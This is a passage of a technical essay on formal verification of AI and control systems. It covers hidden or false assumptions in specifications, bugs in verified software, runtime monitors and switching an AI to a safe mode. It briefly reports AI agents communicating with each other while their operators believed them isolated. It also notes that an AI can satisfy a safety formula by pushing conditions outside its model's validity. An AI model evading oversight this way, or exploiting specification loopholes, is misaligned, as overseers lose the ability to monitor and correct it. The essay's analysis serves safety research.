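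The remedies from synthesis apply quite well here. A test for well-separation would flag the problem if the model limited how fast an operator can work. Without such a limit, even non-conflictingness wouldn't help, since the modeled operator can always answer all two hundred alarms in time. With a realistic limit, no operator can enforce the assumption, as the definition by Aminof and colleagues requires, so the developer has to weaken it. One option is to assume that the operator answers within one minute if no other alarm is open. The verifier must then show that the AI can keep the plant safe with one open alarm at a time, or that the plant stays safe when an answer comes late.

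World models often avoid this logical loophole because they list at least one possible outcome for every state and action, which always leaves the environment a legal move. Aminof and colleagues show that planning domains, which have this form, are proper specifications of an environment. Within the formal problem, the AI therefore can't force the environment to violate such a model.

The system can still make the model false in practice by bringing about a situation whose real outcome is not among those the model lists, and the verifier cannot detect this.

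A careful developer might respond by stating where the model is valid. Let D be the set of conditions under which its predictions are accurate. The obvious way to restrict the claim is

G D → Gua

or "as long as conditions stay within D, the AI is safe". But this brings the loophole back, because an AI that pushes conditions out of D satisfies the formula. It is better to require

G D ∧ Gua

so that staying within D is part of the AI's job. Dalrymple and colleagues want this for world models based on physics. The safety specification itself should forbid the AI to create conditions in which the model stops being valid.

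For physics, this works well in principle. Suppose the model of a reactor is accurate below 400 °C and the reactor starts at 200 °C. The model's prediction for the first step is reliable. If the verifier proves that every permitted action keeps the temperature below 400 °C, the prediction for the second step is reliable too, and so on for every later step. The model only has to be right about D, the region it already covers. The argument requires that engineers know D, that the model's variables can express it, and that outside disturbances can't push the reactor over the limit. Engineers can often meet these conditions, at least with a safety margin.

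### Why the same rule is harder to apply to people

With people, the first difficulty is defining D. If drivers become more aggressive around autonomous cars, as in the example by Dalrymple and colleagues, a model fitted to today's traffic is valid only while drivers' attitude to these cars stays the same. To require the cars to stay within D, the developer would need a variable for that attitude, a way to measure it, and a prediction of how the cars' behaviour changes it. If the model lacks the variable, the step-by-step argument for the reactor can't be applied, because the verifier can't tell that conditions are approaching the limit.

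No single action leaves D, either. Each time a car brakes for an aggressive driver, it does exactly what its specification requires, but drivers may learn from a million such encounters that they can cut in without risk. A rule against individual actions that leave D would not prevent this change in their behavior.

Many systems are also meant to change people's behaviour. A medical adviser that never influenced what patients do would be useless. The specification would have to permit the intended influence and forbid influence that makes the model's assumptions false, but the intended influence may itself make them false. For example, the model may assume that patients seek a second opinion, and patients who learn to trust the adviser may stop seeking one.

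The developer can instead enlarge the model to cover the changed behaviour. A model that already includes very aggressive driving remains valid when drivers become more aggressive. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of over-approximation, and it is probably the best available answer, but it has the same drawback as assuming that a pedestrian may step out at any moment. Forbidding the AI to leave the model's domain is therefore a good rule for the physical part of a world model but is not enough for the part about people.

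### Exploiting an error and causing one

A policy can also fail because the world model was already wrong when the developer verified it. For example, the forklifts used the shortcut before Delgrange's warehouse robot arrived.

Optimization makes such errors more dangerous than their average size suggests. If a hundred policies all have a true failure rate of 1%, but the model's estimates range from 0.5% to 1.5%, an optimizer that picks the lowest estimate will choose a policy rated at about 0.5%. The developer will then believe that the policy fails half as often as it does. Even if the estimates are right on average, the optimizer selects a policy whose failure rate the model underestimates.

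The aggressive drivers are a different problem. The model of their behaviour may have been accurate on the day of verification, and it became wrong because of the cars. The two problems call for different tests:

| | The policy exploits an error | The policy causes an error |
|---|---|---|
| When the model is wrong | Before deployment | Only after deployment |
| Example | The shortcut that forklifts already use | Drivers who learn that autonomous cars always give way |
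| Can tests before deployment find it? | Yes, if they cover the right situation | Only if they reproduce people's reaction |
| Does it help to keep several plausible models? | Yes, if one of them is right | Not if all of them describe behaviour before deployment |

In synthesis, the algorithm finds strategies that break an assumption because the rules of the game include those strategies. A verifier's fixed world model doesn't include changes in drivers' habits, so an optimizer can't select for those changes, and they happen as a side effect. An AI that keeps learning after deployment could be more troublesome, because if a change in people's behaviour raises its reward, the learning process may reinforce whatever causes that change, even though the change isn't in the world model.

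Dalrymple and colleagues warn that using powerful AI will probably create unprecedented situations, and that developers should assume conditions will shift away from those they tested. They are arguing against relying on tests alone, but the point applies equally to a world model fitted to pre-deployment data. A gradual rollout can reveal some changes early, while few autonomous cars are on the road. Other changes may come only when these cars are common enough for drivers to form habits around them.

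## How do wrong and unstated assumptions go unnoticed?

An assumption may be false from the start or become false after deployment. Either way, the system can do anything once the assumption fails and still count as correct under the specification Ass → Gua.

Bloem and colleagues illustrate this with a flight control system that has to work correctly as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at the same time. The limit is reasonable because with more planes it may be impossible to meet every deadline. But when a 101st plane arrives during operation, the controller is free to stop serving planes altogether if the synthesis algorithm treated this situation as one the system had already won. An engineer would rather have the controller ignore the extra plane or respond a little more slowly, and some groups of 101 planes might not need any reduction in service.

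The arbiter described earlier, which keeps both grants off forever after the first double request, uses the same freedom. The formula allows this behaviour as well as better ones, but a tool that also tries to make the circuit small may produce it.

Engineers can rarely delete the assumption, since they typically add assumptions only where they need them. They also won't discover that it is false during normal operation. As long as no more than 99 planes arrive, the controller behaves exactly as it would if more could never arrive.

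### Twenty students and 599 specifications

Ma'ayan and Maoz followed a university class through a 13-week semester to see how software engineers cope with synthesis. The twenty participants were senior undergraduates who worked in pairs, and more than half of them already had jobs as software engineers. They spent the first four weeks learning the specification language Spectra, including what its constructs mean but deliberately not how the synthesizer works. In the remaining nine weeks, each pair wrote specifications for a robot that reaches a target while avoiding obstacles, a patrolling robot, a robot vacuum, and the traffic lights at a junction. The researchers collected 599 versions of 88 specifications and 2,809 chat messages.

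About 12% of the specifications the students committed were unrealizable. The true rate was probably higher, because students could repair a specification before committing it. The problem came up 242 times in the messages and commit logs, about a tenth of all discussion. But an unrealizable specification is the easiest kind of mistake to notice, since the tool returns no controller.

The repairs are more worrying. One team's junction specification was unrealizable because fog might last for ever, and the team couldn't then guarantee that cars would eventually drive. So it added the assumption GF ¬fog, which means that infinitely often there is no fog. Synthesis failed again, this time because of roadworks, and the team assumed that these too would be absent infinitely often. The third attempt failed because of fog and roadworks in combination. The likely reason is that the two assumptions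 still let fog and roadworks take turns, so that one or the other always blocks the road. To exclude this, the team would need

GF(¬fog ∧ ¬roadworks)

which doesn't follow from the first two assumptions. All of these are plausible things to assume about a junction. But the students arrived at them because synthesis had failed, just as the assumption-mining tools do, and not because they had found out anything about the weather.

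Specifications that were not well-separated caused trouble later, when teams watched their controllers run. One team had assumed that a robot's engine problem disappears in the same step that the robot reaches its starting point. In Spectra the environment moves first at each step, so the engine's recovery would have depended on a move the robot had not yet made. The team found the mistake by rereading its simulation code, and changed the assumption so that the engine recovers one step later.

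Two teams wrote assumptions where they meant guarantees. One wanted its patrolling robot to return to the start whenever the engine had a problem, but the robot sometimes continued its patrol. The team had put this requirement on the left of the arrow in Ass → Gua, as an assumption, so the controller could rely on it being met and did not have to enforce it. The other team made the same mistake with a "freeze mode". Its specification was still realizable and well-separated, so neither check revealed the mistake.

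All participants found bugs in specifications that had passed both checks and that they had believed correct. The participants were beginners using a single tool, and experts would presumably make fewer mistakes. But the specifications were also small. The median one for the junction had 17 assumptions and 30 guarantees, far fewer than it would take to describe a real city street.

### Tests that can't fail

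The students checked their controllers mainly by simulation. Every team wrote a program that generated random cars, pedestrians and weather, then ran its controller against the program and watched the screen. One team had thought that everything was working because some problems "only occurred once in many runs".

*Validating the Correctness of Reactive Systems Specifications Through Systematic Exploration* (Ma'ayan, Maoz and Rozi, 2022) presents a more thorough method, an algorithm that generates a small set of scenarios that together cover every reachable combination of values for any two variables. For a delivery robot with six variables and more than 8,000 reachable states, 21 scenarios with 46 states in total were enough. Ten pairs of students tried the tool on junction specifications they had already submitted as correct, and nine pairs found new bugs. In one specification, a car could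 turn into a road while pedestrians were crossing it, because the team had confused the variables for two lanes.

These bugs were mistakes in expressing what the students wanted. The method can't find a false assumption in the same way, because the scenarios it generates never violate the specification's assumptions. Every scenario satisfies Ass, and the controller is correct by construction for Ass → Gua, so Gua holds in every scenario whether or not the real junction satisfies Ass. Checking the guarantees therefore can't tell us whether the assumptions are true of the real junction, however many scenarios we run. A person watching the scenarios can notice behaviour that the guarantees should have forbidden but didn't, which is how the nine pairs found their bugs. The researchers' benchmark experiment also tested for missing guarantees. They deleted safety guarantees one at a time and found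 that the generated scenarios revealed the gap about 1.7 times as often as random scenarios did.

A simulator that the students write by hand is a little better, because it may violate an assumption by accident. But the same people wrote the simulator and the specification, so a wrong belief about traffic would probably end up in both. Ma’ayan and colleagues acknowledge that their study could not find bugs caused by misunderstanding the real environment. For example, their delivery robot drops its box if it carries one at top speed, a physical limitation nobody had known about. The generated scenarios include a robot carrying a box at top speed, but a simulator that doesn't model falling boxes would not reveal the problem, so someone has to run that scenario on the real robot.

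One pair of students also made its tests less informative without meaning to. The scenarios showed that cars could collide if freeze mode was on at the start. After the students added an assumption, the collisions no longer occurred. They probably assumed that freeze mode is off at the start, in which case the tool stopped generating the scenarios that had revealed the problem. That assumption may be reasonable, but if it is wrong, cars can still collide and the tests can no longer show it.

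### What the forklift's sensors reported

Maoz and Ringert discovered a wrong assumption almost as soon as they ran their Lego forklift in a real environment. They had assumed that after the robot turned, its distance sensor would show a clear path at the next step. The synthesized controller looked fine when they inspected it, but in the lab the forklift drove into a corner, turned 90 degrees, faced another wall and stopped.

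They considered the weaker assumption that the sensor would eventually show a clear path after a turn. This was still too strong, because it allowed the forklift to turn once, then stand still and wait for the obstacle to disappear. In the final version, the path eventually clears only if the forklift keeps turning or backing up.

The more serious failures came when the researchers changed the timing. In the first variant of the forklift, the controller waited two seconds after each action, so its sensors took their readings at rest. In the second variant it ran continuously, with a cycle of about 50 milliseconds. The specification hardly changed. Maoz and Ringert added two assumptions and two guarantees and removed nothing. But the sensors were less reliable in motion, and their errors violated assumptions that had caused no such trouble before:

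| Assumption | What the sensor reported | What the forklift did |
|---|---|---|
| The station reading doesn't change while the forklift stands still | A station where there was none, and then, once the forklift had stopped, no station | It kept stopping, in an endless loop |
| The forklift meets at most two low obstacles between stations | An obstacle that came and went, because its distance was at the limit of what the sensor detects | It drove on and no longer stopped for obstacles |

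The first requirement on the researchers' list was "Do not run into obstacles." The written assumption, that there were no more than two obstacles on the floor, may well have been true. But a controller detects obstacles only through sensor readings, so this assumption depended on an unwritten one, that the readings are accurate.

Some assumptions stay unwritten because they are too hard to express. Maoz and Ringert wanted to assume that the forklift could pick up cargo at every station. Writing this in GR(1) might have required a map of each station and of the ways to drive around it, so they weakened a guarantee instead.

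### Sixteen bugs around verified software

Formally verified software is a good place to look for unwritten assumptions, because other people have tried to break it. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each runs on several servers that have to stay consistent even if messages get lost or, in some cases, servers crash.

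The researchers found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols that keep the servers consistent, although these are notoriously difficult to implement and the researchers spent more than eight months looking. Eleven bugs involved the "shim layer", which connects the verified code to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three in the verification tools. Most of the shim-layer bugs came from ordinary beliefs about computers:

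| What the developers took for granted | What can happen | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading from a connection once returns the whole request | Only part of the request has arrived | The Verdi server crashes |
| The network delivers every update exactly once | A packet arrives twice | Chapar may overwrite a newer value with an older one |
| If a file of saved data doesn't open, it doesn't exist | The operating system is short of memory for a moment | Verdi recovers without that data and returns wrong results |
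| A message can be of any size | The network protocol has a limit | Verdi stops responding to clients |
| There is always enough stack memory | A server that has fallen 500,000 requests behind tries to catch up | The leading Verdi server crashes |

The last row is the most interesting because the crash occurred in code generated from the verified source. The function did what the proof required, but the proof didn't cover how much memory it would use. The researchers didn't find this bug until they had fixed two others, which caused failures when a server was only about 200 or 2,500 requests behind.

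Chapar's developers replied that consistency is guaranteed if the communication properties in their formal semantics hold. That is a fair defence of the theorem, which has the form Ass → Gua, and they had stated the assumption. But their code sent updates over UDP, which may lose or duplicate packets, so the assumption was false in their own system. An assumption can go unnoticed even when someone has written it down, if the person who has to make it true isn't thinking about it.

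The specification bugs are harder to classify. IronFleet's server carries out each request only once, even if the request arrives twice, but its specification didn't require this. The researchers disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers said they had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness didn't include this property. An application programmer with a different definition would still get wrong results. Because of one of the tool bugs, IronFleet's build tool could report that a program had passed verification when the theorem prover had crashed, even if the program asserted "false".

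The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is still good evidence that the proofs worked. The researchers also looked at a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users.

It also helped that the remaining bugs were concentrated in the specifications, shim layers and auxiliary tools, which typically amounted to a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for exactly these parts. Some leave out the verified code and check directly whether, for example, messages between servers arrive intact. Another tool makes the network and disk misbehave in as many ways as it can within what the operating system permits, such as duplicating packets or interrupting a write halfway. Unlike scenarios generated from a specification, these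 tests can fail when an assumption is false. They detect 13 of the 16 bugs, but the researchers built them after finding the bugs, so that rate is not a reliable estimate for a new system.

### The fine print of a proof

*What the Proofs Assume*, published by the developers of the seL4 operating system kernel, lists what their proofs take for granted. The list includes the hardware, about 340 lines of assembly code (for ARM processors), about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel, and the assumption that devices with direct access to memory don't overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets don't leak also assumes that the hardware model contains every channel through which information can flow. The developers acknowledge that this assumption is false because the model leaves out timing, so the proof covers only the channels in the model.

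A list like this makes a reviewer's job much easier, because it replaces thousands of lines of code with a few specific things to check. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, agree that this is a large part of a proof's value. But the reviewer can check only what is on the list, and the paper gives examples of assumptions so basic that they are easy to leave off. Formal models of computers usually assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. In a "row-hammer" attack, the attacker changes a cell without writing to it. Similarly, if a program read an array only after checking the index, it once seemed safe to conclude that it would never touch anything outside the array. But modern processors run ahead and may do the read before the check is complete, which leaves traces in the processor's cache that the older models didn't include. The Spectre attack, which became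 public in January 2018, exploits this behavior.

Other assumptions are present in the model but hard to find. Murray and van Oorschot examined a formal model of ARM processors about 7,000 lines long. ARM's manual says that certain instructions produce an "unknown" value, which may vary from moment to moment. The model represents this value by a single fixed constant, so someone could use it to prove that such an instruction always gives the same result. This inaccuracy probably doesn't matter for proving that programs can't read each other's data, which is what the researchers used the model for. It could matter a great deal for another theorem, so nobody can certify a model as accurate without knowing what it is for.

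Few people will read a proof's assumptions closely. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it. In February 2018, Google listed more than 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 together with words such as "unhackable" or "bug free". Murray and van Oorschot compare a proof's assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy. The comparison is good, except that the people who write a proof, unlike insurers, may not know everything in their fine print.

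Software can do some of the reading. *Using Proof Dependencies to Manage Verification Projects* (2026) describes audits that show which assumptions each proof used and which ones a developer left in by mistake. If a library's trusted description turns out to be wrong, the audits also identify every proof that relied on it. But they wouldn't show an assumption that nobody thought to enter, like the one about memory cells.

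### When AI writes the proofs

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) lists what readers have to trust to rely on its proofs, including the compiler and the assumption that programs calling the code respect its preconditions. It also states that the proofs don't cover leaks through side channels. AI agents wrote most of the proofs, but their output doesn't have to be trusted because a proof checker verifies it.

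The boundary has been less clear in some cryptographic software. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries advertised as formally verified. Nine were in code that the proofs didn't cover, and one of these caused real decryption failures in part of the encryption used by the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs themselves, for instance a wrong constant. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but the two projects differed considerably in how well they documented the limits of their proofs. However, according to Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, the older verified library HACL*, with about 135,000 lines of generated code, has had only "several bugs" in nine years of use.

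The clearest example of an assumption nobody chose comes from the project mentioned earlier, in which Claude proved properties of 123 open-source libraries. To avoid writing specifications by hand, the project used the libraries' existing fuzz harnesses, small programs that call a library with random data to see if it crashes. Claude had to prove that each harness never crashes on any input up to 64 megabytes. This uncovered hundreds of bugs. But a harness typically calls the library's functions in one fixed order, and *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proof covers only that order.

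They illustrate this with a small library that reads data from a stream. Suppose the stream is 64 bytes long and a program asks for 40 bytes, then for 40 more. Only 24 bytes are left, so the second call should return 24. But the library compares each request with the total length of 64 instead of the 24 bytes remaining, so it copies 40 bytes and reads 16 bytes past the end. The test harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it. A proof that the harness never crashes is correct, but it depends on the assumption that every program reads only once. No one chose that assumption; it came from the harness, whose author only wanted to exercise the library quickly.

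Lim and colleagues propose a different kind of harness, which turns its input into any sequence of calls that the library's rules allow. AI agents extract these rules from the code and documentation, and use LTL to express the ones about call order. A proof about such a harness would cover every program that uses the library correctly. The researchers have published harnesses for 29 libraries as challenges for others to solve, because these proofs are much harder. The prover must handle arbitrarily long sequences of calls and the state the library keeps between calls.

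For AI systems acting autonomously in open-ended settings, the evidence of unnoticed wrong assumptions so far comes from incidents rather than failed proofs. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, reported that AI agents had been communicating with each other while their operators believed they were isolated. No formal guarantee was involved, but a proof checker would have accepted a proof that falsely assumed the agents were isolated.

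Lim and colleagues' remedy would be difficult to apply to general-purpose assistants. This is an inference, since they write only about software libraries. Someone can work out the legal ways to use a library from its documentation, and a program that breaks those rules is at fault. A general-purpose assistant has no such rules for most of what its users do. They may paste in a stranger's email, ask about one medicine without mentioning another they take, or connect the assistant to a tool its developers have never heard of. For a proof to cover these situations, a developer would first have to describe them, and the ones nobody thinks of would be missing from the model, just as the second read was missing from the harness.

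## Can a running system tell when its assumptions fail?

A monitor is a component that watches a running system or its surroundings and reports when a stated property fails. It can't check an assumption that nobody has written down, such as the one about the order of library calls. Designers can try to build a monitor for a written assumption, so that the system can react when the assumption fails. Whether this works depends partly on logic and partly on what the sensors can measure.

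### Violations that never show

A monitor can detect a broken safety assumption, such as G ¬(r1 ∧ r2) for the arbiter's two clients, at the first step when both requests are on. The run through that step is called a bad prefix because no continuation of it can satisfy the assumption.

The liveness assumption that client 1 keeps giving the bus back can be written GF ¬h, where h means "client 1 is requesting and holding the bus". It has no bad prefixes, because the client may always let go at the next step, so a monitor can never detect a violation. A monitor can't confirm the assumption either, because a client that has released the bus a million times may keep it forever the next time. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) makes both points about formulas of the form GF s. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) gives G(request → F answer) as another example and notes that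 many commonly used liveness properties have the same problem.

An assumption can count as "monitorable" even if a monitor can never detect its failure, which is what we need to know. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) call a property monitorable if every finite run has some continuation that settles whether the property is true or false. F p is monitorable in this sense because p may still occur, which would settle that F p is true, but a monitor can never report that F p has failed. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) therefore uses a separate term, "bad monitorable", for properties that have at least one bad prefix or that every run satisfies. Even that is too weak for our purpose. The two arbiter assumptions joined together have a bad prefix, namely any run with a double request, but a monitor would still miss a client that never lets go.

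Conner and colleagues point out that an undetected liveness failure does limited damage in GR(1), because the safety guarantees still apply. If client 1 never releases the bus, client 2 waits forever, but the arbiter still never grants the bus to both clients at once.

### Adding a deadline

A designer can make the liveness assumption checkable by adding a time limit:

G(h → F≤50 ¬h)

Here F≤50 means "now or within the next 50 steps". The monitor is now just a counter, and a bad prefix is one in which h stays on for 51 steps in a row. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) makes the general point that "something good will happen eventually" is a classic liveness property, but "something good will happen within a certain time" has many characteristics of safety.

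The deadline is a stronger assumption than GF ¬h, since a client that needs 60 steps violates the deadline but not GF ¬h. If the designer puts the deadline into Ass, the arbiter may do anything once a client is late. It seems better to keep GF ¬h in the proof and use the deadline only in the monitor, so that a late client causes an alarm but doesn't void the guarantee. As long as every client meets its deadline, GF ¬h holds too.

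A longer deadline reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real failures. For the client described earlier, which releases the bus with probability at least 0.1 at every step, a deadline of 50 steps gives up to about five false alarms per 1,000 turns. A deadline of 100 steps cuts this to fewer than three per 100,000, but the alarm for a real crash comes twice as late.

### Assumptions made to be checked

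The assumption-mining tools described earlier didn't check whether the assumptions they proposed could be monitored at run time. *Introspective Environment Modeling* (Seshia, 2019) makes this a requirement. Its method is for systems whose designers don't know how the environment behaves, or even which objects are in it. The designers analyse the system's controller and sensors, rather than modelling the environment directly, to find an assumption Ψ under which the system meets its specification Φ. Ψ may mention only the system's own state, its sensor readings and its outputs. It must also be efficient to monitor, and it must fail well before Φ does, so that the system has time to react.

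Seshia's example is an autonomous car travelling at 20 m/s past a line of five slow cars, any of which might pull out. The car can't promise never to hit anything, because it doesn't know about every object. The specification therefore covers only objects that its sensor detects, and only the next two seconds, which is the time Seshia allows for braking to a stop within 40 metres. Working out what the other cars would have to do to cause a collision gives this assumption:

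- The nearest car moves sideways at less than 1 m/s.
- The second car moves sideways at less than 0.5 m/s.

The other three are beyond the braking distance, so they can do anything. The car rechecks the assumption every few milliseconds. If the assumption fails, the car switches to a degraded mode with a weaker guarantee.

The arithmetic contains a slip. A car that brakes evenly from 20 m/s to a stop averages 10 m/s, so it needs four seconds to cover 40 metres, not two. This gives the other cars longer to drift across, so the safe limits are probably lower. The slip doesn't matter in an illustration, but in a real car the monitor would compare speeds with the wrong limits and report no problem. A monitor that checks whether Ψ holds can't establish that Ψ is enough to guarantee safety.

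Seshia also describes an algorithm that derives such assumptions from counterstrategies. It searches only formulas of the form G(a → ¬X b), meaning that b never comes right after a, so the monitor needs to store only one step. This excludes liveness assumptions, such as the AMBA assumption that slaves are ready infinitely often, which the tool by Alur and colleagues recovered.

The algorithm provides an early warning by representing the counterstrategy as a graph and blocking every path to a violation at least T steps before the violation occurs. In a small example, a semi-autonomous car has to follow another car while a third may cut in and block its view. With T = 1, the algorithm found three combinations of moves by the other cars that should make the controller hand over to the human driver. Seshia acknowledges that the method is hard to scale, needs a road divided into squares, and uses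 a very simple model of the sensors.

### Monitoring what nobody can measure

The assumption often concerns something the system can't measure. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, studies an aeroplane that uses a neural network to estimate its position from camera images as it steers along a taxiway. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of its direction. The network is too complex to verify, so the researchers analysed the rest of the system and computed the weakest assumption about the network's estimates that keeps the plane safe.

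The plane needs the network because its true position is unknown, so a monitor can't compare each estimate with the true position. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore computed another assumption that involves only the estimates. This assumption is in general more restrictive, because it has to reject any sequence of estimates that might be dangerous.

In this case the monitor effectively tracks the plane by dead reckoning. It uses the plane's starting position on the centre line, the command the controller will give for each estimate, and where the model predicts that command will take the plane. It will catch every dangerous estimate if the model of the plane's motion is right. But the model doesn't include wind, so the monitor wouldn't detect a gust that pushes the plane sideways.

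The researchers also calculated how often the monitor would interrupt the plane, using the network's error rates on 11,108 images. The probability of an alarm tends to 1 as the plane keeps taxiing, though more slowly with a more accurate network.

### From yes or no to a probability

A monitor can also estimate the probability that an assumption holds. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, proposes this for an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. The vehicle's safety proof assumes, among other things, that the error in the measured distance to an obstacle is below some limit. The monitor has no access to the true distance, so it can only estimate how likely this is.

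The researchers then combine the monitors according to which assumptions currently matter. Whether the detector tends to miss obstacles matters only when the vehicle has detected none, and whether it tends to report obstacles that aren't there matters only when the vehicle has detected one. The formula in the paper accidentally swaps these two assumptions. A monitor built from it would ignore missed obstacles whenever the detector reports nothing, which is when they are dangerous.

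*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that large AI models could draft monitoring rules from requirements and counterexamples. It cautions that generating a monitor does not by itself provide run-time assurance. The swapped formula shows why someone should check the rules before using them.

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea in two simulations. In one, a car with a weak engine had to get up a hill within 110 steps. In the other, the underwater vehicle had to keep the right distance from the pipeline, with a one-in-three chance that a fin would get stuck. Each system had two assumptions, each with its own monitor. The simplest way to combine the monitors' probabilities was to multiply them, so confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. This is exact only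 if the assumptions are independent.

If the combined confidence predicts safety, it should be higher at moments followed by success than at moments followed by failure. In pairs with one moment of each kind, this was true 78% of the time for the car and 82% for the underwater vehicle. Guessing would score 50%, and the individual monitors scored between 66% and 80%, so combining them helps, but not enormously.

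It also helped that the systems usually failed when their assumptions did. In those cases, the car succeeded only 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time. If a proof relies on very cautious assumptions, they will often fail without causing harm, and a monitor for them will raise many false alarms.

Ruchkin and colleagues write that "false alarms are safe, but missed alarms are not", so they also tuned the monitors to be more cautious. This worked for the underwater vehicle. For the car, the combined monitor stayed overconfident by about 18 percentage points in its worst range, and one of the two underlying monitors became less cautious in its predictions of 90% or more, which an operator would be most likely to trust. The researchers suggest using such monitors as an early warning instead of a "final arbiter of safety".

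### Even an ideal monitor misses things

Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues (2026) measured missed and false alarms directly in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*. One of their tests simulates a plane coming in to land while vehicles cross the runway. The monitor receives noisy sensor readings of the vehicles, estimates the risk of a collision in the next 25 steps, and raises an alarm if the risk exceeds a threshold. The figures below are averages over all thresholds from 0 to 100%.

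| Monitor | Missed alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal monitor, which knows the exact probabilities | 72.5% | 16.4% |
| The researchers' learned model | 71.3% | 17.4% |
| Regression on the same amount of data | 74.8% | 16.5% |
| Neural network with conformal prediction, a statistical method for bounding errors | 38.3% | 50.3% |

The missed-alarm rates are so high partly because the average includes thresholds nobody would choose, such as raising the alarm only when a collision is 95% certain. With a lower threshold, the monitor would miss fewer collisions but give more false alarms. No threshold removes both kinds of error, even for the ideal monitor, because the sensors are noisy and the vehicles' movements are partly random.

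The learned model does well because it stores a range for each probability instead of a single estimate, and the monitor uses the worst case within these ranges. The ranges stay wide where data is scarce. In an artificial test with very rare situations, a model with single estimates rated some highly dangerous situations as low risk, while the model with ranges overestimated the risk.

However, the researchers had to tell the learning algorithm which states and transitions exist. When they withheld some of the variables, the proof that the monitor converges to the ideal one no longer applied, and the monitor sometimes underestimated the risk in a game of snakes and ladders. On the largest airport models, no method came close to the ideal monitor.

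### Switching an AI to a safe mode

An author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, in the reply to a sceptical reader mentioned earlier, suggested monitoring the AI's environment for signs that the world model is inaccurate and, if they appear, switching the AI to a safe mode in which people can disable it. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by another of the paper's authors, describes a monitor that compares incoming data with the model's predictions. If they diverge, a trustworthy backup system or a more conservative policy takes over. The post gives the example of a table-tennis robot trained in a simulation that models the soft rubber of the bat as three extra springs. Nobody has proved how accurate the springs are, but a monitor could detect when the real ball behaves differently from the simulated one.

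Run-time monitoring is useful even with a safety guarantee, because the guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks the condition. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls monitoring "an excellent idea" but goes too far in saying it would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. The commenter is right, though, that the monitor changes what the developer can claim. Suppose a proof limits the risk to one in a million per mission while the model is right. If the model is wrong on one mission in 1,000, the monitor misses a fifth of those cases, and each miss ends in an accident, then missed alarms alone cause one accident in 5,000 missions, which is 200 times the proven limit.

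The switch works only if the world model contains the variable that matters, sensors measure it, the alarm comes early enough, and there is a safe mode whose safety doesn't depend on the failed assumption. These conditions aren't in the post, but they follow from the monitoring research.

A monitor can detect a failure that its model has no variable for, but only if the failure affects something that the model predicts and the sensors measure. The underwater vehicle's model had no variable for a stuck fin, but a stuck fin changes how the vehicle turns, and a monitor could compare its actual turning with the model's predictions. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, adds that a deployed system must also work out what a failed assumption means for safety, and that current learned world models often leave out assumptions and operating limits.

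A wrong probability can take a long time to detect. Suppose a world model gives the rate of a certain accident as one in a million trips, but the true rate is one in 100,000. We would expect about one accident in the first 100,000 trips. But there would be roughly a 10% chance of at least one even if the model were right, so a single accident would be weak evidence against it. It would take several hundred thousand trips, and the accidents that happened during them, to be confident that the model is wrong.

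For faster dangers, the post suggests a "black-box simplex" architecture. An advanced controller runs only while a simpler backup controller could still bring the system back to safety. If the verifier predicts that two more steps would make recovery impossible, the backup takes over at the next step. This is a good way to get an alarm in time, but the prediction comes from the world model, so the switch may come too late if the model is wrong about what the backup can recover from.

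The backup may also depend on the assumption that has just failed. A backup controller that turns the underwater vehicle away from an obstacle is no use if the fin is stuck. Seshia's semi-autonomous car hands over to a human driver, which is safe only if the driver is paying attention. Ruchkin and colleagues leave open how the system should react to low confidence, and note that it would have to detect the problem and also identify its cause.

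Three examples from earlier sections show how much the answer varies:

| | A reactor model that is accurate below 400 °C | A traffic model in which pedestrians never step out suddenly | A medical adviser's model in which patients seek a second opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the variable in the model? | Yes | Yes | Only if the developer thought of it |
| Do sensors measure it? | Yes | Usually, but a parked van can hide a child | Not unless patients report it |
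| Is the alarm early enough? | Yes, if the reactor heats up slowly | Not if the pedestrian is two metres away | Probably not, because patients have already acted on the advice |
| Is there a safe mode? | Shutting down, if the cooling is reliable | Braking, if there is still room | Refusing to answer, which may harm patients who no longer ask anyone else |

The post doesn't recommend guaranteed safe AI for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain to specify safety formally. It calls electrical grids and supply chains more suitable. Their operators already measure many of the relevant quantities, which helps the alarm detect a failed assumption. But engineers can't switch off a grid while they correct the model, so the backup would have to keep the power on, or the main controller would have to keep working after the assumption fails.

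## How much of a guarantee survives a slightly wrong model?

A controller that has to keep working after an assumption fails needs a specification that still demands something of it, and Ass → Gua demands nothing. In their 2014 paper on assumptions, Bloem and colleagues set four goals for a synthesized system:

- Be correct: meet the guarantees if the assumptions hold.
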